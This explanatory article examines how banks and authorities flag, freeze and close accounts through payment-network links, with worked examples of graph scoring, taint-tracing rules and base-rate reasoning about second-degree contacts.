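# Guilt by Network Association in AI-Driven Financial Enforcement

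## How banks and states flag, freeze and close accounts

Guilt by network association means treating a person as suspect because they are linked to someone suspect, without evidence about their own conduct. In finance, the links are mostly payments, and the usual consequence is a restriction on the person's account. A bank may place a hold on one sum, freeze the whole account, or close it. Police, courts and sanctions authorities can order some of these measures, but a private firm often makes the first decision, using records of who paid whom.

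Suppose a fraudster steals $8,000 from a pensioner and spends most of it on a used van from Daniel, who knows nothing of the theft. A week later, Daniel spends $5,500 of that money on furniture at Maria's shop. Daniel is a first-degree contact because he dealt directly with the suspect account, and Maria is a second-degree contact because she dealt only with Daniel. Although Maria has only sold furniture, she is two steps from the fraudster in a graph where each account is a node and each payment is a link.

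### Three reasons a bank might act

Anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring is how banks look for and report suspected proceeds of crime. In the United States, it is based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires financial institutions to keep records and file reports on certain cash transactions and customer relationships, according to the FDIC's examiner manual, *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025). The most relevant report here is the suspicious activity report (SAR), which firms send to the authorities in confidence. British firms filed 866,616 SARs in the year to March 2025, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*.

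In sanctions screening, banks check customers and payments against government lists of people and firms with whom dealings are forbidden. If a customer is on the list, the bank must block the dealing even if nobody suspects a crime, because the dealing itself is unlawful. The typical mistake is therefore misidentifying the customer.

De-risking means ending or refusing business with customers or whole groups to avoid risk, instead of managing the risk case by case. *Understanding Debanking* (Anthony, 2026), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, gives the example of banks near the southwest border of the United States. AML rules required more intensive monitoring there, which raised costs, and banks closed branches and accounts in the area. These closures came from blanket policy, not a model, so customers could lose their accounts without setting off an alert.

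### From alert to closure

Maria's bank can notice her $5,500 in several ways. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual that American examiners use to judge AML programmes, lists staff observations, law enforcement inquiries and the output of monitoring software. Another bank may also pass on a warning. In June 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that receives SARs, told banks that they may share information about suspected fraud with one another in real time, according to American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*. Maria's bank can therefore learn that Daniel is under suspicion before anyone has spoken to either of them.

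An analyst at the bank then reviews the alert, comparing the payment with the account's history and what the bank knows about the customer. An alert alone is weak evidence because the software can flag a payment just for being unusual. FFIEC's examples include an inheritance, a gift and a property sale. The bank's 30-day deadline for filing a report therefore starts only when a review has found the activity suspicious. The analyst does not have to establish that a crime took place, since US rules leave that to law enforcement.

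One person or a committee at the bank decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. The duty to file generally applies to transactions of $5,000 or more that the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect may involve money laundering or other illegal activity. The test concerns the transaction, not the person, so the furniture sale could meet it even if everyone at the bank thought Maria was honest, because stolen money paid for the furniture. FFIEC calls the decision "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on the bank's process rather than on individual reports.

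In the United States, what happens to the account is a separate decision, made largely by the bank. No number of SARs obliges a bank to end a customer relationship, according to FAQs that the credit union regulator, NCUA (2021), issued jointly with FinCEN and the banking agencies. The bank may refuse even a written police request to keep an account open. American Banker's opinion article *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships* lists the possible responses as requests for documents, limits on cash or cross-border transfers, a freeze and, finally, ending the relationship. To close an account, the bank relies on the account agreement that the customer signed.

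In Britain the state gets involved earlier. A bank that moves money it suspects to be criminal may itself commit an offence, so it can first ask the National Crime Agency for a "defence against money laundering". The agency's *Understanding DAMLs and DATFs* (2025) reports over 57,000 such requests in the 2023/24 financial year. *Updated NCA SARs Best Practice Guidance Nov 2025* (Cooper and Omozusi, 2025) explains that the agency has a seven-day notice period to respond, and that a request it doesn't answer in that time counts as granted. If the agency refuses, a further 31 days begin, during which police may serve freezing or restraint orders, according to the law firm Reed Smith. British authorities restrained a record £383 million in the year to March 2025, a total driven by these requests, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*.

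The sum at risk can exceed the payment received. The National Crime Agency warns that a small amount of criminal property may taint a whole asset, meaning that the authorities may treat all of it as criminal because of where part of it came from. Maria's $5,500 might therefore cast doubt on a $40,000 balance. A 2023 statute introduced exemptions for mixed funds, though the agency advises firms to consider taking legal advice on them. When the agency grants a defence, it does not clear anyone, because it makes no finding on whether the money is criminal.

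Customers learn little about this process while it is happening. Banks may not disclose suspicious activity reports (SARs). FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) permits but does not require American banks to tell a customer that a restriction or closure may relate to suspected fraud, and to discuss the payments in question. In Britain, for contracts made from 28 April 2026, providers must give at least 90 days' notice of closure and reasons specific enough for the customer to understand the decision, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025). But firms may depart from these requirements where they have reasonable grounds to suspect serious crime, and this exception could cover customers they have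 flagged over a link to a fraud.

### What counts as a link

Payments are the most common link and the easiest to compute. Official guidance supports examining the people around a customer as well as the customer. FFIEC recommends searching purchases of cashier's checks and money orders for common payees and purchasers, and NCUA accepts that bad press about a customer may lead a bank to examine third parties who transacted with the account.

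Investigators also link people and companies by ownership, family ties, or a shared address, telephone or device. Each type of link is evidence of something different. A payment shows that money moved, but not what either side knew. Owning a company suggests some control over it, at least on paper. Two customers who log in from the same tablet may be one criminal with two identities, or a mother and daughter. A shared address may be a letterbox for shell companies or a student hall.

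Even an account that handled stolen money directly may belong to someone innocent. FinCEN recognises that the holder of a mule account, which is used to pass on stolen money, can be "witting or unwitting".

### Four kinds of automation

People often speak of "the algorithm" that froze an account, but very different machinery can be behind it.

A fixed tracing rule follows the money from a reported theft and places a hold on any funds it reaches. Such a rule would hold Maria's $5,500 without any estimate of whether she was involved. India and Thailand have used systems of this type. Most anti-money-laundering (AML) alerts come from simpler fixed rules that don't trace money, such as one that flags cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000, just under the level at which a bank must report cash to the government.

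Sanctions screening relies mainly on name matching, which compares customers and payment details with a list, usually allowing for variant spellings. Looser matching catches more aliases but also flags more unlisted people with similar names.

A learned risk score comes from a model trained on past cases. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (Eddin, Bono and colleagues, 2021) presents a system in which rules still raise the alerts and a model then ranks them. The model uses each account's payment history, its number of counterparties and its closeness to accounts already known as suspicious. Association therefore affects the score directly, but as only one of several inputs.

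Language models can review alerts even if they did not raise them. They read the file that an analyst would read, summarise it, and recommend dismissal or escalation. This can affect what the human decision maker sees, or whether a human sees the case at all.

The label on a monitoring system is a poor guide to which of these a bank runs. The FFIEC calls a system "intelligent" if it adapts to past activity or compares a customer with a peer group, and neither requires much machine learning. Heather Trew, a lawyer at the American Bankers Association, says that no closure is decided "by an algorithm without human review". She gives no figures, and she is referring to closures, not temporary holds.

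### Why banks tend to act too readily

As Anthony points out, a bank can face fines of hundreds of millions of dollars for keeping a criminal customer. If it drops an honest customer, it loses only the profit on one account, while the customer bears the rest of the damage, such as unpaid wages and missed rent.

Suppose a customer is guilty with probability *p*, and a bank expects a penalty *F* if it keeps a guilty customer and loses profit *m* if it closes an innocent customer's account. Keeping the account has an expected cost of *pF*, and closing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*m*. Closing is therefore cheaper when *p* exceeds *m*/(*m* + *F*). With invented but not unrealistic values of $200 for *m* and $20,000 for *F*, the threshold is about 1 per cent, so the bank would expect to save money by closing an account whose holder is 98 per cent likely to be innocent. If the bank also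 had to compensate innocent customers for the losses that closure causes them, say $3,000 each, the threshold would rise to about 14 per cent.

The law reinforces banks' tendency to report customers and close their accounts. US statute protects banks from civil liability for filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) and for not telling the customer about it. This protection doesn't extend to closing the account, but reports and closures are hard to separate in practice. FFIEC instructs examiners to check whether a bank has procedures for considering closure after continuous suspicious activity. Repeated SARs often created an expectation that the bank would end the relationship, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*, and this may have led banks to close the accounts of legitimate cash businesses such as restaurants and hairdressers.

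Trew objects that banks compete hard for customers and don't want to lose them, which is surely true of profitable customers. The American Banker article argues that banks treat ordinary retail customers as expendable because their margins are low and their accounts are expensive to investigate. It also predicts that banks will drop these customers faster, on the theory that FinCEN now expects a SAR to lead to action. This is one commentator's forecast, and other recent proposals point the opposite way. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed that once a bank has a proper programme in place, regulators should bring certain enforcement actions only over the most serious deficiencies. The Federal Reserve made a matching proposal in July (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). Both proposals would lower *F*, as defined above, without making banks bear more of the customer's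 loss.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is an innocent account that a system flags, and a false negative is a guilty account that it misses. The base rate is the share of guilty accounts in the population before anyone considers the evidence. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are in fact guilty. Imagine a bank with 100,000 accounts, 100 of them guilty, and a system that flags 80 per cent of the guilty and 1 per cent of the innocent:

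| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

The base rate is 0.1 per cent, and 80 of the 1,079 alerts are correct, a precision of about 7 per cent. Statisticians use "false positive rate" to mean the share of innocent accounts that the system flags, here 1 per cent. People in the AML industry often use it to mean the share of alerts that are wrong, here 93 per cent. Eddin and colleagues use both meanings in one paper. They cite an industry range of 95 to 98 per cent, which is a share of alerts, and then tune their model to a rate of 20 per cent, which is a share of innocent accounts.

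A more serious confusion is between false alerts and wrongful restrictions. A false alert takes up an analyst's time, and the customer may never know of it. A wrongful restriction is a hold, freeze, closure or block that cuts off access to money for someone who took no part in the offence. Published figures almost always count alerts. In the data Eddin and colleagues took from a real bank, over 97 per cent of the accounts flagged by the rules were "false positives", and the machine-learning model could remove 80 per cent of these while keeping over 90 per cent of the true positives. That would save analysts a great deal of work, but the figures do not measure how many customers lost an account or how many of those were innocent.

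The researchers counted an account as suspicious if it was on either end of a transfer that the bank had included in a SAR, so suspicious accounts always came in connected pairs. A "true" detection therefore doesn't mean the account holder was guilty. If Maria's bank had reported the furniture sale, her account would have counted as a correct detection.

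## How scoring methods pass suspicion along a network

"Guilt by association" is also a technical term in graph mining, the branch of computer science that looks for patterns in networks. *Exploring and Making Sense of Large Graphs* (Koutra, 2015) uses the term for the general problem of working out the labels of nodes in a graph from the few that are already known, "assuming that neighbors influence each other". The labels can be anything, and Koutra's examples include Democrats and Republicans, and talkative and silent people. A bank would start from accounts that it knows or believes to be criminal and score all the others.

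Scoring methods usually assume homophily, meaning that linked nodes tend to be alike. Koutra compares three standard methods that can use this assumption. A random walk with restart, which is related to Google's original PageRank algorithm, follows links at random from a known offender and occasionally jumps back to the start. An account's score is the share of time the walk spends on it. Semi-supervised learning assigns scores that differ little between linked accounts and stay close to the known labels. In belief propagation, each node repeatedly sends its neighbours a message about how likely they are to be guilty, based on the messages it has received, until the values stop changing.

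Koutra shows that all three methods, though they sound quite different, lead to very similar systems of linear equations (for belief propagation, only approximately). In each system, the score of an unlabelled account is a damped combination of its neighbours' scores, which means that some of the suspicion disappears at every step. None of the methods needs training on past cases, because an analyst chooses the damping and supplies the known offenders.

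### A worked example

Suppose M is a known mule with a score of 1. Shop A has four contacts: M, and three customers who deal only with the shop. B, a friend of M, has two contacts, M and D, and D deals only with B. Everyone except M gets 0.8 times the average of their neighbours' scores. If C is the score of each of the shop's three customers, then:

A = 0.8 × (1 + 3C) / 4 and C = 0.8 × A

B = 0.8 × (1 + D) / 2 and D = 0.8 × B

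The solution is A = 0.38, C = 0.31, B = 0.59 and D = 0.47. If the bank flags everyone above 0.45, it flags D, who has never dealt with M, but does not flag the shop, which has dealt with M.

The shop avoids a flag because it has other customers. M is only one of its four contacts, and the other three pull the average down, even though the bank knows nothing about them. M is one of B's two contacts, so B's score is higher. B is D's only contact, so D's score is always 80 per cent of B's. If D also bought vegetables from a neighbour who dealt with nobody else, D's score would fall to 0.31 and D would no longer be flagged. The averaging rule therefore penalises accounts with few contacts, such as new accounts or those kept for a single purpose. It is also easy to game, since B could lower the score by making small payments to strangers.

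A second problem shows up when a computer solves the equations in repeated rounds. In the first round, B gets 0.40 from M. In the second, D gets 0.32 from B. In the third, B rises to 0.53 because its contact D is now suspicious too. But D is suspicious only because of B, so B's earlier score is being counted again as if it were new evidence. Without this feedback, neither B nor D would have crossed the threshold.

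Belief propagation avoids the echo because B's message to D leaves out whatever came from D. The random walk has the echo, but it divides each account's score among its contacts, whereas the worked example takes an average. The table shows the results of all three rules on the same small graph. Each rule passes on 80 per cent of the suspicion at each step, and the results are scaled so that M scores 1.

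| Account | Averaging | Random walk | Belief propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A, dealt with M | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Friend B, dealt with M | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| D, dealt only with B | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Each of the shop's customers | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.64 |

With the random walk, a threshold of 0.45 flags the shop and B but not D. The shop scores highest because its customers have no other contacts, so they pass all their suspicion back to it. Belief propagation gives the same score to everyone at the same distance from M, however many other contacts they have, and the same threshold flags the whole graph. Koutra proves that semi-supervised learning and the random walk can produce identical scores when every node has the same number of links. In payment networks the number of links varies widely, so the choice of formula partly decides who gets flagged.

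The scores are also useful only for ranking accounts, because belief propagation, as Koutra sets it up, starts every unknown account at a 50% chance of being guilty, far above any realistic base rate.

Homophily itself is doubtful in fraud, because a thief's account is linked to the thief's victims. The pensioner who lost $8,000 in the earlier example is one step from the fraudster, just as Daniel is. In a fraud-detection tutorial, the graph database company Neo4j advises against labelling everyone who paid or was paid by a flagged user, since some of them will be victims. Belief propagation can partly allow for this if someone correctly fills in a table of how likely each type of node is to link to each other type. Koutra gives a version with honest people, accomplices and fraudsters.

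### What a graph neural network does differently

The methods so far pass along a single number by a formula that somebody chose in advance. A graph neural network passes along a whole list of numbers about each account, and it learns from past cases how to combine them. Losavio, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *SALT-GNN*, give the standard form, which in words is:

new list for an account = U(its old list, AGG(its neighbours' old lists))

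Each account starts with a list of figures that describe it, such as the number and size of its payments. AGG condenses the neighbours' lists into one, perhaps by averaging them. U, a small neural network, merges the result with the account's own list. One round of this is a layer, and after the last layer the model turns each account's list into a score. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the mismatch between its scores and the labels on past cases.

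The number of layers sets how many steps away the model can draw information from. A one-layer network scoring D would use B's record but not M's. With two layers, M's record reaches D through B. Records beyond the model's range have no effect on the score, whereas in the worked example suspicion fades with distance but never quite reaches zero.

A graph neural network won't necessarily flag D. It also uses D's own payment history, and if most people in D's position in the training data were innocent, training can reduce the weight of such links. But if contacts of mules in the labelled data usually end up in suspicious activity reports, the model will learn to rely on the contact.

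Losavio and colleagues describe how condensing the neighbours into one list loses information. An average does not show how many neighbours went into it, so two suspicious payers out of four look the same as 200 out of 400. It also hides the spread. An account that collects a criminal sum in many small transfers can have the same average incoming payment as an ordinary one. Many newer models use attention, meaning they learn a weight for each neighbour, with the weights adding up to one. When an account has thousands of incoming payments, even an informative one may get a weight close to zero. Shop A escaped suspicion through the same kind of dilution, except that here the model learns the weights. On three benchmark datasets, the researchers found that models did worse on accounts with many incoming payments. Their own design uses the spread, the extremes and the number of payments alongside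 the attention weights.

### Scoring the shape of the neighbourhood

Suspicion can also arise from the pattern of an account's links, without starting from a known offender. *GARG-AML Against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect smurfing, in which criminals break up a large sum and send it through several other people's accounts. In the pure pattern, one sender pays several helpers, who all pay the same receiver.

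To score an account, GARG-AML takes its second-order neighbourhood, which is everyone within two steps. It separates the direct contacts from the contacts of contacts and then measures density, the share of possible links that actually exist. Smurfing should produce many links between the two groups and few inside either. The basic score is therefore

density between the groups − average density inside the groups

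where the average gives more weight to the group with more possible links. The result lies between −1 and 1. A sender with three helpers and one receiver scores 1, because all three possible links between helpers and receiver exist and the helpers do not pay each other. If two of the helpers did pay each other, one of the three possible links inside their group would exist, and the score would fall to 0.67.

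A mother who sends money to three adult children also scores 1 if the children share a flat and pay only their landlord. In practice, they would spend money elsewhere too. If each child also paid one shop that the others did not use, only six of the 12 possible links between the children and those they pay would exist, and the mother's score would fall to 0.5 even though her own payments had not changed. Deprez and colleagues flagged accounts scoring above 0.5 in their experiments, so she would narrowly avoid being flagged.

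A second version of the method uses the direction of payments. It sorts the accounts into sending, middle and receiving accounts, and lowers the score when money flows back. The researchers also feed each account's score into decision trees, a kind of learned model, along with the lowest, highest and average scores of its neighbours. This lets a neighbour's score influence the account's own, as in the earlier methods.

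GARG-AML appeals to banks mainly because an analyst can see which links produced a score. Tracing a score is much harder with a graph neural network, even a two-layer one that uses links within the same two steps of an account.

### Tracing stolen money

Fixed tracing rules calculate the taint of each sum of money, regardless of what kind of person holds it. Taint here means the share of the sum that counts as criminal. Much of the research is about Bitcoin because its transactions are public.

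In *Tendrils of Crime*, Ahmed-Rengers, Shumailov and Anderson (2020) imagine a wallet that holds three stolen bitcoins and seven clean ones. Under the poison rule, everything that leaves the wallet counts as stolen. Under the haircut rule, every payment from it counts as 30 per cent stolen. Under the first-in-first-out rule, coins count as leaving in the order they arrived, so each payment can be clean, stolen or a mixture.

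*Probing the Mystery of Cryptocurrency Theft* (Tironsakkul, Maarek and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with the same quantities, in which the holder pays out nine bitcoins and then one more. The table shows the number of tainted bitcoins in each payment.

| Rule | In the payment of 9 | In the payment of 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Haircut | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3 |
| First in, first out (clean coins arrived first) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
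| First in, first out (stolen coins arrived first) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The poison method treats all ten bitcoins as stolen, although only three were. Haircut keeps the stolen total at three but marks both recipients. Under first in, first out, the person who receives one bitcoin gets either a wholly stolen coin or a wholly clean one, depending on the order of events in someone else's wallet.

The same rules can apply to a bank balance. Suppose Maria's $40,000 balance includes the $5,500 from Daniel, which arrived last, and she pays a supplier $4,000. The poison rule taints the whole payment, and the haircut rule taints $550 of it. First in, first out taints none of it, because her older money leaves first. The National Crime Agency's warning about tainted assets describes something close to the poison rule.

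Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues applied the poison and haircut rules to two or so major bitcoin thefts from 2014. By 2017, the taint had reached more than 90 per cent of the wallets active on the network. This was a calculation and nobody blocked those wallets, but it shows how far enforcement could reach without a limit. The two rules always reach the same wallets, since both mark every payment from a partly tainted one. The 90 per cent therefore includes wallets with only a trace of stolen money, and the researchers do not report how many held a substantial share. They argue that taint this widespread cannot help the victims, because taking the stolen fraction back from every holder would amount to a tax on all users.

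Some researchers prefer first in, first out, which English law has applied to disputed funds in accounts since Clayton's case in 1816. This rule keeps the taint on particular coins, so it spreads much less, and an investigator can also trace a coin back to its origin. They built a public tracing tool on it. Tironsakkul and colleagues object that the order of coins within a bitcoin transaction is arbitrary and chosen by the sender, so a thief who knows the rule can arrange the coins to send investigators after the wrong payment. They propose assigning the taint to the largest payments first, because they expect the small ones to be change in most cases. They admit that this fails when someone uses a large sum to buy something cheap.

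Some methods combine tracing with the kind of scoring described earlier. Povše and Hercog (2019), in *Taint analysis of the Bitcoin network*, followed the proceeds of a theft in June 2011 through a month of transactions. Of the 505,473 addresses in their data, 227,656 (45 per cent) could have received some of the money, the furthest of them 1,660 steps from the thief. When they passed on the thief's full score at every step, all of these addresses came out equally tainted. They then tried two ways of weakening it:

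- Passing on taint in proportion to the amount paid left roughly 100 addresses that they thought worth treating as tainted. A thief can defeat this by splitting the money into small pieces.
- Dividing the taint at each step by the distance from the thief left 100 to 200. Along a single chain, the score falls to a half at the second step, a sixth at the third and less than one per cent at the fifth. A thief can defeat this with a long chain of transfers.

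A combination of the two left about 400 suspects. The theft and the data were the same throughout, so the drop from 227,656 came from the change of rule alone. The researchers had no list of guilty addresses to check against, and they chose the cut-offs by looking at where the scores levelled off. They warn against harsh action based on the score alone. They also point out that if an address is tainted regardless of the amount it receives, a criminal can taint strangers' addresses by sending them tiny sums.

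### Hubs and shared identifiers

Suspicion spreads far in few steps largely because of hubs, which are nodes with very many links. In a payment network, a hub might be a supermarket, an employer or a cryptocurrency exchange.

In *No Data Is Not No Risk*, Iwata, Laurmaa and Hisano (2026) measured the effect on a graph of company ownership with 11.4 million entities. They started from firms with recorded misconduct and counted how many other firms lay within a given number of steps.

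| Share of other firms within | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting paths through hubs | 9.4% | 22.5% | 92.4% | 93.7% |
| Leaving those paths out | 8.8% | 21.2% | 26.4% | 27.9% |

A hub here is an entity with at least 1,000 neighbours, and there were only 230 of them. Hubs hardly matter within two steps of an offender. At the third step they connect almost everyone to an offender, so a link at that distance is almost no evidence about the firm. These are ownership links, so this may happen at a different step in a payment network.

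How much harm a hub does depends on the scoring rule. Suppose M from the worked example shops at a supermarket with 1,000 other customers, who deal with nobody else. Averaging gives the supermarket a score of about 0.002 and its customers slightly less. Belief propagation, with the same settings as before, gives the supermarket 0.80 and each of the 1,000 customers 0.64. It assumes that linked accounts are usually alike, which is unreasonable for a supermarket and its customers, but the formula applies this assumption to every link unless someone specifies otherwise.

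Designers deal with hubs in several ways. Iwata and colleagues keep them but limit their model to a random sample of at most 100 neighbours of any firm. Deprez and colleagues split the network into closely connected communities and delete every link between them. They accept that this may split a laundering pattern that spans two communities. Tironsakkul and colleagues stop tracing stolen coins when they reach an address with exceptionally high activity, assuming it is an exchange where the thief cashes out. Povše and Hercog suggest exempting exchanges because these would check incoming funds themselves, but they could not identify the owners of most of the hubs in their data. Stopping at hubs protects ordinary customers, but it also gives launderers a good reason to move money through hubs.

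Shared identifiers cause a similar problem, since a telephone number, a device or an internet address can connect people who have never met. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, rates a shared device as a stronger sign of collusion than a single payment, and a model that merges all links into one type loses that difference.

*Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (Liu, 2025) describes a system in use at a large payment platform that distinguishes hard links from soft links. Hard links are shared telephone numbers, email addresses, payment cards, bank accounts and national identity numbers. Soft links are shared devices, browser cookies and internet addresses, which can be coincidental, as when strangers use the same public Wi-Fi. The system merges all accounts connected by hard links into one "super-node".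 It then adds up the soft links between super-nodes, uses a learned model to find dense clusters, and ranks these for analysts to investigate.

The merging reduced 25 million accounts to 7.7 million super-nodes, the largest of which contained 847 accounts. The system merges accounts connected by a chain of hard links, even if they share nothing directly. If Ann shares a telephone number with Bob and Bob shares a payment card with Carol, all three end up in the same super-node. The system also pools warning signs such as disputed payments across the super-node, so Carol's disputes become part of Ann's record. This is correct when the accounts belong to one fraudster with three identities, but it may be badly wrong when they belong to a family. Liu reports high precision for the clusters overall but does not say how often a super-node combined different people.

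Adding up scores can also flag people who have many weak links to fraud. Another part of Neo4j's tutorial gives each identifier a fraud ratio and scores users by the sum of their identifiers' ratios. A traveller who has used ten hotel networks, each with a ratio of 3 per cent, would get the same total as someone with one identifier at 30 per cent. The tutorial therefore also sets a limit based on the average ratio, which would remove the traveller from the list.

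### When old suspicions become training data

A model that learns from past cases needs examples of guilty accounts, and in banking these usually come from earlier suspicions. Eddin and colleagues, for instance, took theirs from a bank's suspicious activity reports. This can create a feedback loop in which the system's output is used as evidence the next time it flags accounts.

In the worked example, suppose the bank flags D, an analyst files a report, and the bank adds D to its list of known suspects, which raises D's score to 1. Then E, who deals with nobody else, sells D a bicycle. E's score is 0.8, well above the threshold, but without the report it would have been 0.25. Damping was supposed to make suspicion fade with distance from M, but the report has restored it to full strength at D, two steps away. B's score also rises, from 0.59 to 0.80, because B now appears to be connected to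 two criminals.

A graph neural network can pick up the same error less visibly. If analysts tend to report the contacts of reported people, the training data will often label such contacts guilty, and the model will learn to give the link more weight. Closing accounts makes the error harder to correct. The bank never sees what D would have done with the account, so it gets no evidence that the label was wrong. Criminals whom nobody has reported also go into the training data as innocent.

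Some evidence supports the individual parts of this loop, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in money-laundering reports. Liu notes that fraud labels are scarce and biased towards patterns that systems already detect, and gives this as a reason for using a method that needs no labels. Iwata and colleagues cite research in which firms that receive a rating attract more analysts, and so more scrutiny. In their own database, about two-thirds of firms have no recorded incident since 2007, but coverage varies with a firm's size, country and sector, so a clean record may only reflect a lack of scrutiny.

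Their remedy is to treat firms without a recorded incident as unknown instead of innocent. The training formula assumes that 12 per cent of firms are really offenders and reduces the penalty for giving an unlabelled firm a high score accordingly. As they acknowledge, this works properly only if the recorded offenders are typical of all offenders, which selective scrutiny makes doubtful. It also corrects only one of the two errors in the labels. The formula allows for unrecorded offenders but treats every recorded offender as genuine, so it would not help D.

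## How much a link to a suspect proves

Launderers spread their work over many accounts, so a bank that checks each account alone will struggle to catch them. Deprez and colleagues point out that criminals use mules to distance their own accounts from a crime. The account that receives a victim's money may belong to a recruit, with the organiser one or more steps further on. This is the best reason for looking at second-degree contacts.

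Each of a mule's payments also looks ordinary on its own. Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, describe a typical sequence as a salary-sized credit, a debit on the same day and a cash withdrawal. *AMLgentex* (2025) simulates 100,000 accounts, 1,850 of which launder money. The launderers' payments differ only slightly in size and number from everyone else's, though this partly reflects the assumptions built into the simulation.

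Ahmad and Deodhar tested how much links help detect mule accounts, using five years of records from Indian banks. They compared a graph neural network that could use links to shared addresses, postal codes and counterparties with decision-tree models that used only a summary of each account's own record. The test group had 14,110 accounts, including 373 confirmed mules. The graph model found 337 of the mules and wrongly flagged 68 other accounts, while the best tree model found 222 and wrongly flagged 58.

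The 115 extra mules are good evidence that links help, mostly with the less obvious cases. Among the 100 accounts each model scored highest, one tree model was right 99 times and the graph model 92 times. Links may not explain the whole gain, because the graph model also saw the timing of individual payments, which the summaries left out. The share of accounts that were mules was also high, at 2.6 per cent. If only one account in 1,000 were a mule and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 15 per cent of its flags would be correct, instead of 83 per cent.

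### How strongly offenders cluster

A link to a guilty account is evidence of guilt only if guilty accounts deal with each other more than chance would predict. Published measurements of this from real payment data are rare. One comes from T-Finance, a dataset of 39,357 anonymised accounts. Human experts labelled 4.58 per cent of them anomalous because their behaviour suggested fraud, money laundering or online gambling. *Partitioning Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection* (2024) gives T-Finance a clustering score of 0.4363, calculated as

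(share of normal accounts' links that go to normal accounts − share of accounts that are normal) + (share of anomalous accounts' links that go to anomalous accounts − share of accounts that are anomalous)

where a negative bracket counts as zero. The normal accounts can contribute at most 0.046, because they already make up 95.4 per cent of the total. The anomalous accounts must therefore contribute between 0.391 and 0.436, which means that 44 to 48 per cent of their links go to other anomalous accounts. That is about ten times their share of the population. Even so, more than half of their links lead to accounts that the experts considered normal.

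The figure depends heavily on the type of link. The same calculation gives 10 to 13 per cent for T-Social, a dataset that links accounts by friendships of more than three months, if 3 per cent of all accounts are anomalous. *Uncovering Insurance Fraud Conspiracy with Network Learning* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compared three kinds of link among people claiming on Alibaba's insurance for return postage. Fraudulent accounts clustered in the graph of shared devices but not in the graph of payments. Postage fraud is very different from money laundering, but the result suggests that payments may not reveal a ring even when shared devices do.

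Offenders can also distort the pattern. *When Heterophily Meets Heterogeneity* (2024) describes fraudsters who disguise themselves by dealing with innocent accounts, which links those accounts to a criminal. In *DGraph* (2022), a dataset of borrowers, the links are the emergency contacts that borrowers name. Fraudsters may name false contacts, so someone can be linked directly to a fraudster they have never met.

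Other measurements may overstate clustering because of where their labels come from. *Detection of money laundering groups using supervised learning in networks* (2016) used reports to AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, and labeled people who had previously been suspected of laundering. If investigators find new suspects by following links from old ones, the suspects will be clustered whether or not the criminals are. Ahmad and Deodhar's labels also come from investigations, so they could have the same problem.

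Links sometimes don't help to detect suspicious accounts. *TRACK* (Lim, Tae and colleagues, 2027) tested learned models on a real interbank network of 452,816 accounts and rated them by average precision (a perfect ranking scores 1). A tree model that used only a summary of each account's own activity scored 0.648, while the best model that drew on neighbouring accounts scored 0.615. The paper's own model, which read each payment individually along with the history of both parties and passed no information along the network, scored 0.672. The test favoured models that concentrate on an account's own payments, because it counted an account as suspicious if any of its payments was flagged. As in Eddin and colleagues' data, this meant that both parties to a flagged payment counted as suspicious.

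### From one step to two

Suppose a bank confirms that M is a mule. M has 30 contacts and each of them has 30 more, which makes 900 second-degree contacts if none overlap. Suppose also that 3 of the 30 and 9 of the 900 are complicit, and that one account in 1,000 is guilty in the bank as a whole. These numbers are illustrative, and they favor the case for using links, because they make a first-degree contact 100 times as likely to be guilty as the average customer, compared with about ten times in T-Finance.

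| | Complicit | Innocent | Probability of guilt | Probability after further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-degree contacts | 3 | 27 | 10% | 69% |
| Second-degree contacts | 9 | 891 | 1% | 17% |
| Average for the bank | 1 in 1,000 | 999 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

A second-degree contact is ten times as likely to be guilty as the average customer, but if the bank froze all 900 accounts, it would cut off 891 innocent people to reach nine guilty ones. That is 99 innocent people for each guilty one, compared with nine if it froze only the first-degree contacts.

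The last column assumes that the bank finds something else about the account that is 20 times as likely if the holder is guilty. Bayes' rule gives the new odds of guilt:

odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the person is guilty

For a first-degree contact, the evidence raises the odds of guilt from 1:9 to 20:9, or 69 per cent. For a second-degree contact, it raises them from 1:99 to 20:99, or 17 per cent. To bring a second-degree contact up to 69 per cent, the evidence would have to be 220 times as likely if the person were guilty as if they were innocent, rather than 20 times.

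The further evidence might be that an account passes on most of its incoming money within an hour. If 80 per cent of complicit accounts and 4 per cent of innocent ones do this, the bank would flag about seven of the nine complicit second-degree contacts, along with 36 innocent ones. Only about 17 per cent of the flagged contacts would be complicit, but the bank would leave the other 855 innocent people alone. Whether 17 per cent is enough to act on depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

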